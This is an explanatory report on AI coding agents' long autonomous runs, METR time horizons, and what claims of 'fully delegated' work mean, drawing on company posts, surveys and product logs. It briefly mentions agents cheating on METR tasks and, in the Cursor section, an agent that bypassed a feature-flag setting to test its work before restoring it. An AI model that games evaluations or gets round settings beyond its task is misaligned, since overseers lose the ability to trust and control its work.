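*Running a Codex Agent for 42h*, a developer's first-person account of a run that lasted 42 hours and 17 minutes, is far more informative than the companies' announcements. The developer had spent a career writing iPhone and Mac software and was now building a desktop application in TypeScript, a programming language common in web development. The code's names and structure followed Apple habits, which confused the agents and would probably have confused other TypeScript programmers. The agents had to reorganise the code, without changing how the application behaved, into a hexagonal architecture, which separates an application's core behaviour from its windows, storage and other surroundings.

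The developer spent about a day writing the specification, with help from agents, before the 42 hours began. The specification defined the target structure and vocabulary, which parts of the code could depend on which, and how tests should imitate outside services. The codebase already had strong tests, and the 42 hours don't include the time it took to write them.

The plan divided the main part of the migration into 18 checkpoints, each of which had to leave the application ready to release. At every checkpoint, the agents changed one part of the code, ran checks, and fixed whatever failed before moving on. The checks were automatic searches for common errors, tests of individual parts, tests of parts working together, and scenarios run on the live application.

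A lead agent kept the migration moving, worker agents made the changes, reviewer agents inspected them, and an "architecture gatekeeper" agent checked them against the specification. The developer considered the ordinary, non-AI checks just as important because they turned a vague goal into specific repairs. For example, a rule that the code for a window may never contact an outside service directly gives an agent a specific fault to find and fix, which an instruction like "make it cleaner" does not.

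The 42-hour run had 18 checkpoints, which took an average of about 2 hours and 20 minutes each. The run was therefore more like 18 well-specified tasks in sequence than one long problem, though a mistake at an early checkpoint could have damaged all the later ones.

When the run ended, the code had passed all the checks. The developer opened the application, found that it worked and was surprised that such a large change had gone so smoothly. The run was expensive, and the developer calls it a personal record rather than a normal working method. The product is private, so outsiders can't inspect the result. The account doesn't mention a person reading the changed code before the migration finished, so most of the review seems to have come from other agents and automatic checks.

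Migrations suit long runs unusually well because the old application already defines the correct behaviour. The developer expects the same method to work for large new features. It may, but someone would first have to decide what the feature should do and write tests for it, which would probably take much longer than a day for a project of this size.

### Cursor's week-long browser

In January 2026, Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, announced in a post that AI agents had built a web browser. He said that they had worked for a week without interruption or human intervention, and that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that the post drew more than six million views. Hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model coordinated their work across millions of lines of code.

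The phrase "without any human intervention" covers the week, but people had done important work before it began. Cursor chose the project and built custom software to coordinate the agents and, in Goldman's words, keep them from "descending into chaos". The software assigned agents roles as planners, workers and judges. A lone developer who left one agent running for a week would not have had this software.

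Choosing to build a browser also helped Cursor's agents. Browsers are very complicated, but public standards specify in detail how they should handle web pages, and anyone can compare a new browser's output with Chrome's. The agents didn't have to find out what customers wanted or settle disagreements between departments.

Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer who works on long-running agents, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today", but that the browser was better than anything earlier models could have built. Goldman describes it as buggy and incomplete, and the method as costly and not ready for business use. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, had predicted that someone would build a browser largely with AI by 2029. He said he might have been off by three years and was very surprised to see something so capable so soon.

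It is hard to judge from these opinions how well the project succeeded. Goldman's article doesn't include a test by an outsider who built the published code from scratch, or a list of websites that the browser displayed correctly. Truell's modest wording gave readers fair warning of the browser's limits. The evidence supports a claim that the agents produced an ambitious prototype, but not that a company could hand over a comparable project and get back a product.

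Bill Chen, an OpenAI engineer who evaluates the company's models, argued that the longer the task an AI system can finish on its own without losing track of what it is doing, the more intelligent and general the system is likely to be. This is plausible if length means difficulty, but much less plausible if it means elapsed time, because a system that built a browser quickly would then score worse than one that built the same browser slowly.

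### Three ways to count hours

Suppose a skilled contractor would need ten hours to write a program that finds errors in a company's old invoices. A developer gives the task to an agent at 5 p.m. and goes home. The agent works for 25 minutes and then asks for permission to install a piece of software. The developer approves the request at 9 a.m. the next day, and the agent finishes at 9:15.

| Quantity | What it counts | Result |
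|---|---|---|
| Wall time | Clock time from the request to the result | 16 hours 15 minutes |
| Active time | Time the agent spent working | 40 minutes |
| Human task length | Working time a skilled person would need | 10 hours |

If the developer had stayed to approve the request at once, the wall time would have fallen to 40 minutes and the other two figures would have stayed the same. A ten-hour task can therefore take an agent 40 minutes. An agent can also spend all night repeating a failed fix that a person would have got right in half an hour.

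Active time is also ambiguous. If the agent starts a set of tests that takes three hours, the computer is busy but the model is generating nothing. Most people would count those hours as work, and the 42-hour migration probably included many such hours, because the agent ran the full set of tests at every checkpoint.

Active time can also exceed wall time when agents work in parallel. OpenAI adds up agent time this way for its research organisation, where agents run for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, or almost 25 hours per researcher per day. One agent working around the clock could nearly supply that, but so could six agents working in parallel for about four hours each, so the total could be reached without any long run. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, the figure measures running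 time rather than successful experiments or researchers' productivity.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures task difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says it is not how long agents can act autonomously. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Agents often write code in one attempt and need to look up fewer things.

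To find out how long the tasks take, METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' completion times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. For tasks without reliable completion times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

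An agent then attempts each task six times without any human help, within a limit on tokens and time. METR reviews suspicious successes and counts clear cheating as failure. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human task length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

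For example, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model that OpenAI had seen working for more than 24 hours. The plausible range was 75 minutes to almost six hours. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times out of five, was only about 30 minutes. These two horizons imply a β of roughly 0.8. On that curve, the model would complete about a quarter of tasks that take a person ten hours.

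The same model had a record run of more than 24 hours and a time horizon of less than three hours. These results don't conflict. The long run may have consisted of many manageable pieces, as the 42-hour migration did, and METR excludes such work from its definition of a long task. For example, METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are easy to split up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the next step depends on everything tried before.

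METR also tested whether the features that allow long runs would raise the horizon, and found no sign that they did. In preliminary tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed to do worse with a simple program that used compaction than with METR's standard setup, and worse still inside Codex, where its horizon was under an hour. The comparison was imperfect because METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks. METR also allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, but going beyond five million helped only modestly.

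In a later METR comparison using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat METR's own, more general setups. METR didn't find this very surprising, because people mostly use these tools interactively and often check the agent's work, whereas nobody helps an agent during a METR task. Even with no user present, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to save its changes.

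### METR's results from November 2026

Models' time horizons have grown so fast, from about one hour in March 2025, that METR ran short of sufficiently long tasks. By May 2026 it was warning that its existing tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

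A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours, or more than three full working days. An agent several times faster than a person might finish such a task within a working day. The people who attempt METR's tasks don't know the codebase in advance, so METR compares the tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor would face. An engineer who had worked on the code for years might need much less time, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent could replace three days of an experienced employee's work.

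*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The reanalysis accounted for uncertainty in METR's human completion times, which often come from only a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the difference between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, that could also distort the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

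In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily after that. A model can therefore go from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons with the early part of METR's chart, but if anything makes the more recent gains more impressive.

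There is more disagreement about how far these results extend to less tidy work. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

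Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR-style time horizons from models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks and compared them with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Some of the company data came from OpenAI's November follow-up to its September account of agents in research.

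A gap that large matters to anyone who plans to give an agent real work. But Naam's title overstates his case. Many of the long horizons he criticises are other people's extrapolations, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible for any model, an objection that Naam addresses. His comparison also does not undermine the growth that METR measured, including the rise from one hour to 27 hours on tasks with a clear right answer.

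### Records and ordinary use

A record run shows that an agent can work for that long under those conditions, but not how often it does. A company might start 1,000 long runs, see 990 stall in the first hour and announce the longest of the other ten. None of the announcements above includes the number of attempts. In the forum discussion about the run of almost 24 hours, another Codex user asked for advice because their agent stopped every two minutes to ask questions, even after they told it "do not ask me, I go to sleep".

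The length of a run is also weak evidence of how closely people supervised it. A single turn can contain corrections, as in the login-page example, and "minimal oversight" might mean one glance at the screen or a dozen corrections. The account of the 42-hour run is more convincing on this point because it explains that a day's worth of written rules and a set of checks that could reject bad work took the place of a supervisor.

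The length of a run also isn't a measure of how useful the result was. When the forum user asked the agent how much of the original task it had completed, it estimated 65% to 70%, and nobody in the discussion reported checking that estimate. In the same announcement as its 24-hour claim, OpenAI advised developers that reviewing an agent's work becomes more important as runs get longer. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need 22 hours to get through the chat application that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in 30 hours.

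## Sessions said to be fully delegated

A developer who says she delegated a task to an agent may mean that she typed none of the code, that she approved none of the agent's individual actions, that she made no decisions between the request and the result, or that she didn't check the result. Companies rarely make clear which they mean, though their best-known claims mostly support the first two meanings. Anthropic also studied who makes the decisions in ordinary sessions and found that people still decide most of what the agent should do.

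### One pull request, three developers

Three developers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each merge the login page from the earlier example, and their pull requests contain exactly the same changes.

- Ana spends half an hour on the plan with the agent and decides along the way that five wrong passwords should lock an account. She then turns on auto mode, corrects the agent twice while it works, tries the page in her browser and reads the diff.
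- Ben sends one detailed message to a background agent and goes to lunch. When he gets back, he reads every changed line and merges.
- Chloe types the first line of the file herself and asks the agent for the rest. She approves 30 permission requests without reading them, then merges without opening the page.

| Meaning of "delegated" | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed no code | Yes | Yes | No |
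| Approved no individual action | Yes | Yes | No |
| Made no decision between request and result | No | Yes | Yes, if reflexive approvals don't count |
| Did not check the result | No | No | Yes |

Chloe gave the page the least thought, yet she is the only one who fails the first two tests. Those tests are also the easiest to measure, because typing and approvals leave records and attention mostly doesn't. Ana could truthfully say that AI wrote 100% of her login page and that she approved none of the AI's actions, even though she steered the work throughout.

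Ben made his decisions before the request and put them in a long message, so whether he appears to have made any depends on which part of the process is counted. Anthropic's training material on plan mode recommends something similar. The engineer asks what the plan could break and which step is riskiest, and keeps revising it until a colleague who never saw the conversation could carry it out. The agent can then often implement the change in a single pass. This work looks fully delegated if it is counted only from when the engineer accepts the plan, but counting from the first message includes a long discussion.

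Approving individual actions may not provide much oversight. Anthropic tested auto mode against an average user clicking through prompts, in part through a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, and reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the result is plausible because people may stop reading prompts after approving many of them. A developer can also give up approvals and still check the code. For code that the user is reviewing, Anthropic's guide to permission modes recommends the mode that accepts edits automatically.

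Developers who let agents commit code without approval may still review it later. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, reports from Cursor's usage data that the share of developers who let agents create commits without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. He describes the 40% as developers who no longer personally check the code, but a commit usually comes before the pull request, so they could still read the whole diff afterwards. He also calls the figure a share of changes in his heading, but a share of developers in the text.

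### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer a finer scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, with five levels, each named after the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement.

| Role | How the work is divided | On the login page |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs everything, and the agent helps when called | The developer writes the page and asks the agent to complete some lines |
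| Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time | She writes the password check while the agent builds the form |
| Consultant | The agent leads but asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks how many wrong passwords should lock an account |
| Approver | The agent contacts the user only about obstacles it can't resolve and consequential actions | The agent settles on five attempts and asks only before changing the live user table |
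| Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can only watch or shut it off | She follows the activity log |

The consultant and approver roles are the hardest to distinguish. In Feng and colleagues' running example, an agent writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. It may ask a consultant what the report should look like, whereas with an approver it chooses a format and asks only for confirmation. In both cases the agent stops once and gets one reply, so you couldn't distinguish the roles by counting interruptions or turns.

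Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, and an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. On this view, how much users delegate to a model doesn't show how good it is. They also propose a test that would connect autonomy to capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and evaluators add more user involvement in each round until it passes. This would measure the least help the agent needs, whereas company claims about delegation describe how much help people gave.

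The scale is better suited to classifying whole products than to describing a developer's working day. Within one session, Ana was a collaborator while planning and closer to an approver afterwards. Ben behaved like an observer, but most background agents would have let him step in, so by Feng and colleagues' definition his agent wasn't at the highest level. The roles also describe only what happens while the agent works, so they don't cover Ben's ability to reject the pull request afterwards. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to classify the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. For coding agents, such a classification would need a separate entry for who reviews the code.

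### Cherny's 22 and 27 pull requests

In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, posted that he had shipped 22 pull requests the previous day and 27 the day before that, "each one 100% written by Claude". He added that he didn't even make small edits by hand (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Fortune (2026) reported that by June he hadn't written a line of code by hand for about eight months.

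This is a very clear claim of the first meaning. Twenty-seven pull requests in a nine-hour day averages one every 20 minutes, which suggests that he ran several agents at once or prepared some of the work earlier.

Willison, the independent researcher who commented on Cursor's browser, quotes Cherny's totals for thirty days ending in late December 2025. Cherny landed 259 pull requests with 497 commits, adding 40,000 lines and removing 38,000. That is between eight and nine pull requests a day, roughly a third of his rate on the two days in January. The average pull request had about two commits and 154 added lines. Since he removed almost as many lines as he added, much of the work must have replaced existing code.

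If the 27 pull requests were of average size, they contained about 4,200 new lines. At 500 lines an hour, the speed assumed earlier for the chat application, a person would need more than eight hours to read them. Cherny may have merged smaller changes that day, read quickly, or left some of the checking to colleagues and other agents.

His way of working is better documented, and it doesn't fit the third meaning. In his own thread, copied on Readwise, he says he starts most sessions in plan mode. According to Stulberg's summary in *Claude Code for Everything*, he then goes back and forth with Claude until he likes the plan, and lets it make edits without asking him. On Feng and colleagues' scale, he starts as a consultant or collaborator and becomes something like an approver.

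Cherny's team also steers the agent through a shared file of instructions, which Claude reads in later sessions. Team members add a note whenever they see Claude do something wrong, and they update the file several times a week. During code review, Cherny often tags Claude on a coworker's pull request to have it add another note. Because of these notes, a later session may need no corrections, and a count of its turns would not show the earlier steering.

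Cherny said in February 2026 that Anthropic was still hiring developers because someone has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers and decide what to build next.

### Cursor's cloud agents

On February 24, 2026, Cursor published the post *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, in which Nelle and Robbins wrote that more than 30% of the pull requests the company merges "are now created by agents operating autonomously in cloud sandboxes". A cloud sandbox is an isolated computer on a remote server. At least one news report gave the figure as 35%.

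In *How we set up our cloud agent environment*, an undated later post, Hogan and Saripalli report that this share of pull requests rose from roughly one in ten in December to more than half. They also say that cloud agents write a majority of the code Cursor ships, but that doesn't follow, because the share is of pull requests, not lines of code.

Because these agents run on their own machines, the claim is good evidence that developers weren't approving each command. It is weaker evidence on the other points, even on whether developers typed any of the code. Cursor lets users control the agent's remote desktop and edit code there, so a pull request that an agent "created" could include lines a person typed.

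Nelle and Robbins print one of the prompts behind such a pull request. A Cursor developer wanted the page for each software plugin to link to its source code. The prompt specifies which file to link for each kind of component, how to construct the links, where to show them, which icon to use and which plugin to test. The developer had therefore made most of the product decisions before the agent started. The prompt contains at least five distinct instructions, compared with the median of 1.8 steps per prompt that Huang and colleagues found among experienced developers.

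The agent still did a great deal by itself. It wrote the feature and recorded a video of itself clicking through the links. A setting for unreleased features hid the page, so the agent bypassed the setting for its test and then restored it. It also resolved conflicts with other people's changes and combined its work into one commit. The prompt didn't explain how to do any of this, and a year or two earlier a developer would have had to do most of it.

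Cursor doesn't say how many of the pull requests took a single message, but people often seem to send more, judging by its figures for customers' cloud agents in June 2026. Cursor reports that about a third of one-turn conversations opened a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns. Of those pull requests, 67% from the one-turn conversations and 59% from the longer ones merged. Roughly 22% of one-turn conversations therefore ended in merged code, compared with at least 47% of the longer ones. The extra messages may not have caused the difference, because many one-turn conversations were probably questions that didn't need a pull request. Still, some merged cloud-agent work clearly involved a dozen or more messages from a person.

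Nelle and Robbins write that the developer's role is to set direction and decide what ships. They present agents that merge their own pull requests as a future goal. Hogan and Saripalli write that for many tasks engineers can now merge and deploy an agent's code without first copying the branch to their own machines. Engineers can still read the diff on the web or watch the agent's recorded demonstration, but a video of a working login page wouldn't show whether the page stores passwords safely.

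Review practices outside Cursor vary a lot. Amplifying (2026) sampled 120 public pull requests from Cursor's agent that people merged between July 30 and August 28, 2026. In projects that belonged to a company or had at least ten stars (GitHub bookmarks), a human other than the author had reviewed 77.8% of the pull requests, compared with 35.8% across all the sampled projects. Many of the unreviewed changes presumably came from people working alone on small projects. A change would also count as unreviewed if someone read the diff and merged it without leaving a formal review on GitHub.

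### What "automation" meant in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic's Economic Index, a research series on how people use Claude, labelled most Claude Code conversations "automation". The category included tasks that users handed over completely, as the word suggests, but also feedback loops, in which the user kept returning, for example to report an error. Ana's session could have counted as automation even though she corrected the agent twice.

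The label makes more sense for simpler requests. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) uses asking Claude to translate something into French as its example of fully automating a task. Calling a software task automated can hide many rounds of requests and answers, whereas a translation usually involves only one. The 2025 figure is now mainly of historical interest because agents and the ways people use them have changed so much.

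### Anthropic's study of its own staff

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic asked staff how much they could delegate. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year.

Staff reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. These answers are consistent because an engineer can use Claude in nearly every task and still hand over hardly any of them completely.

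The 0–20% figure may be a broad answer band. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks about delegation 12 months ahead and offers five bands, the lowest of which is 0–20%. If the question about current work used the same bands, an engineer who could delegate nothing and one who could delegate most of a day each week would have chosen the same answer.

Anthropic also notes that some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean work that needed no verification, and others work that needed only light oversight. Ben's login page would count only under the second reading. Anthropic concludes that engineers set a high bar for the phrase, which seems right given what they said in the interviews.

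Engineers tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring. One said Claude was excellent wherever checking took little effort compared with creating. The engineers kept design decisions for themselves, along with anything that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. A security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer would propose, and it took experience to see the problem. These engineers chose what to delegate partly by how easily they could check it, so delegation did not replace checking.

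Between February and August 2025, the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The number of actions Claude took in a row without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Easier tasks probably don't explain the fall in human turns, because Claude's ratings of task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

Anthropic summarises the second change by saying that Claude Code now generally handles around 20 actions before it needs a person. This is an overstatement, because the figure is the average of the longest chain of actions in each transcript, and most chains must have been shorter. The count of human turns includes a "yes" and a page of corrections as one turn each, so people could send fewer messages while giving just as much direction.

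The survey's sample was not neutral. Just over half of the respondents answered a general post on the company's internal chat, and the rest answered direct messages, about 31% of which got a response. The answers weren't anonymous, and all the respondents worked for the company that makes the tool. They would have had more reason to exaggerate delegation than to play it down, which makes the low figure more convincing. But the figure dates from when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the best models available, and the same engineers could surely delegate more now.

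A broader Anthropic survey of roughly 9,700 Claude users produced higher numbers, but it asked what share of their work AI could handle. Someone might give a high estimate without ever having handed that work over. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, about 33% of respondents put the share at 30–60%, 14% put it at 60–90%, and around 4% said Claude could do their entire job. Since only 18% chose a band above 30–60%, the headline is accurate only if nearly everyone in that band meant at least half.

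### Who decides what to do, and who decides how

The best evidence on the third meaning comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers used a model to work out who made the decisions in each session, rather than asking people how much they delegated.

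The model lists all the meaningful decisions in a session and sorts them into planning and execution. Planning decisions include what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions include which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The model then attributes each decision to the user or to Claude. In Ana's session, the rule about locking accounts would be a planning decision by the user, and the choice of which file to put it in would probably be an execution decision by Claude.

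On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Their share of all decisions depends on how many there were of each kind. If a session had 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, the user would have made 7 planning decisions and 8 execution decisions, or 30% of the total. A company could accurately report that AI made 70% of the decisions in that session, even though the user made 70% of the decisions about what to build.

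A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Claude took about eight actions per turn in sessions where users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Claude therefore tended to take more actions per turn when it made more of the decisions, but even when it did most of the planning, it didn't normally work for hours between messages.

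People who knew more about a task got the agent to do more work per message. The model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand. In novice sessions, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. The pattern held when Anthropic compared work of similar kind and value. A long stretch without human input can therefore mean that the person gave good instructions, as Ben did, rather than that they contributed little.

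Expert sessions also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit. About 15% of novice sessions met this standard, compared with 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. The method may explain part of that gap, because one sign of expertise was what users asked Claude to verify, and users who ask for tests leave more evidence of success. But the rate of at least partial success, which doesn't require such evidence, also rose with expertise, from 77% to 91–92%.

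These findings all depend on how a model labelled the transcripts. Anthropic checked some of the labels against automatic records and found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This supports the labels for type of work, but it doesn't test whether the model correctly identified who made a decision. If Claude suggests three approaches and the user replies "the second one", the decision could reasonably be attributed to either. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but both could make the same mistake, and Anthropic says many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

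The transcripts also leave out decisions that people make elsewhere, such as a rule that Ana's team agreed on in a meeting, and they don't show whether anyone later used the code.

The biggest limitation is that Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, where software starts the agent and nobody converses with it. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a substantial share of activity, and the most fully delegated work is probably concentrated there. The 70% figure covers only interactive sessions with Claude, so applying it to all coding agents would understate how much people delegate.

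### Which meaning each claim supports

| Claim or finding | Typed no code | Approved no individual action | Made no decision in between | Did not check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherny's 22 and 27 pull requests | Yes | Partly, since he accepts edits automatically after planning | No, if the clock starts before the plan | Not shown |
| Cursor's 30%, later more than half | Probably, for most of the code | Yes | Not shown | No, developers still decide what ships |
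| "Automation" in the 2025 Economic Index | Not shown | Not shown | No, where users returned with feedback | Not shown |
| Anthropic staff who could fully delegate 0–20% | Implied for that share | Implied for that share | Yes, for that share | Depends on how each person read the question |
| Anthropic's 400,000 sessions | Not measured | Not measured | No, in the typical session | Not measured |

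## What product logs show about turns, approvals and interruptions

Product logs show how long an agent worked before it stopped, whether it needed permission and whether anyone interrupted it, but they can't establish who made a decision. They cover far more people than a survey could and don't rely on memory or estimates. In all the logs available for 2026, a typical Claude Code turn lasts about a minute or less, and roughly one in a thousand lasts most of an hour or longer. Experienced users approve fewer individual actions than beginners but interrupt more often. Anthropic concludes from its own logs that agents could work more independently than people let them, but the logs support only part of that claim.

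### What a log leaves out

Suppose the developer asks for her login page at 2:00 p.m., the agent makes 12 tool calls and stops at 2:03, and she sends a correction at 2:20. The log contains both messages, the tool calls, the times and her permission setting, so it shows a three-minute turn and a 17-minute gap. It doesn't show whether she watched the agent during the turn, or whether she spent the gap reading every changed line, asking a colleague how many wrong passwords should lock an account, or making coffee. It also omits planning done elsewhere and later reviews.

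Researchers often remove even more to protect privacy. *TraceLab* (2026), a collection of Claude and Codex logs, keeps the times and the number of characters in each message but drops the text. Readers can see that an average request led to about 11 tool calls, but not whether the person's next message thanked the agent or corrected it.

Some of the messages logged under the user's label come from the program around the model, which sends reminders, stored instructions and scheduled prompts. *TraceDance* (2026) separated these from the messages people wrote. In an average Claude Code session, people wrote 5.8 of the 7.8 user messages. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that also runs on a schedule, they wrote only 3.3 of 10.7. Counting every user message as human would give about two tool calls per human message for OpenClaw, when the true figure is nearly seven, and 6.7 for Claude Code instead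 of nine.

Findings from logs also depend on which sessions are included. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that saves each session alongside the code it produced. If a developer gives up and discards the agent's work, the session never reaches the dataset. Vendors' own logs include such sessions, but outsiders can't inspect them.

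### How long turns last

For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic timed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly from mid-January.

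Anthropic isn't sure why it fell. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The growth in users could also explain the flat median. Even if every existing user let the agent work for longer, enough new users with short requests could keep the median at 45 seconds.

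Two later sets of logs allow a comparison. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code logs up to late April 2026 from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Baumann and colleagues studied sessions from January to September 2026, and they also measured turn length only for Claude Code.

| Logs | Median turn | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
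|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all interactive users | About 45 seconds | Not given | Over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Jellyfish Research, business customers | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues, open-source developers | About 20 seconds | Not given | 55 minutes |

Jellyfish calculates the length of a turn by subtracting its start time from its end time, converting the result to minutes and adding one. Its median of one minute is therefore the lowest value the formula can give, and it doesn't show whether the typical turn took 20 seconds or 45. The added minute hardly affects the 94-minute figure. Jellyfish labels these numbers as session lengths, but its separate chart of turns has a 99.9th percentile of roughly 70 to 100 minutes for most of the period, so the table probably shows turn lengths too.

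If her turns were typical, a developer who sends 50 messages a day would get one above the 99.9th percentile about once every four working weeks. The number of actions per prompt is skewed in a similar way to turn length in minutes. In the 400,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed in June, a prompt set off about 10 actions on average, but about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt and one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

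Many turns are short because the requests are small. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 12.6% of prompts concern version control, such as saving a commit, and another 18.2% ask the agent to explain existing code or behaviour. Turns that began with a request for new or reworked code averaged 6.3 minutes. Averages like this are far above the median because a few very long turns pull them up. The median turn length hardly changed in these data and the longest turns fluctuated, although Baumann and colleagues write that agents now work autonomously for longer.

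Short turns can also add up to a lot of agent time, especially when several agents work at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used OpenAI's logs to calculate the total length of each person's Codex turns in a day. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of turns. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running all day. Like the agent workdays that OpenAI reported for its researchers, this total doesn't show how long any single turn lasted.

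The method excludes any gap of more than 30 minutes without a response, on the assumption that the agent was waiting for its user. It therefore counts a 25-minute test run as agent work but not a 40-minute one. Running agents in parallel was also much rarer outside OpenAI. During one week in June, 28.6% of users inside the company had five or more agents working at the same time, while about two thirds of outside users never had more than one.

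### What happens in the longest turns

Jellyfish examined a small sample of turns above the 99.9th percentile. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for a build system, which automatically assembles and tests a program. Another checked something every ten minutes and produced no output. Jellyfish also sorted 341 very long sessions that built new features by type of work. It reports that much of the time in sessions on user interfaces and data processing was spent waiting for tests and other jobs, while sessions on logins and permissions had the least idle time. It based these explanations partly on the text of commits and pull requests, which is poor evidence of waiting. The three-hour example still shows that a long turn can contain very little work by the agent.

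The longest turns also seem to involve little supervision, which Jellyfish Research defines as the percentage of a turn's time in which a human is involved. Supervision was 30% or less in 83% of turns above the 99.9th percentile by length, but in only 9% of turns below the 90th. However, Jellyfish defines a turn as agent activity that ends just before the next human input, so the human share should always be zero. Jellyfish says it combined turns into sessions to study supervision, which may explain the human time, but it reports the results by turn.

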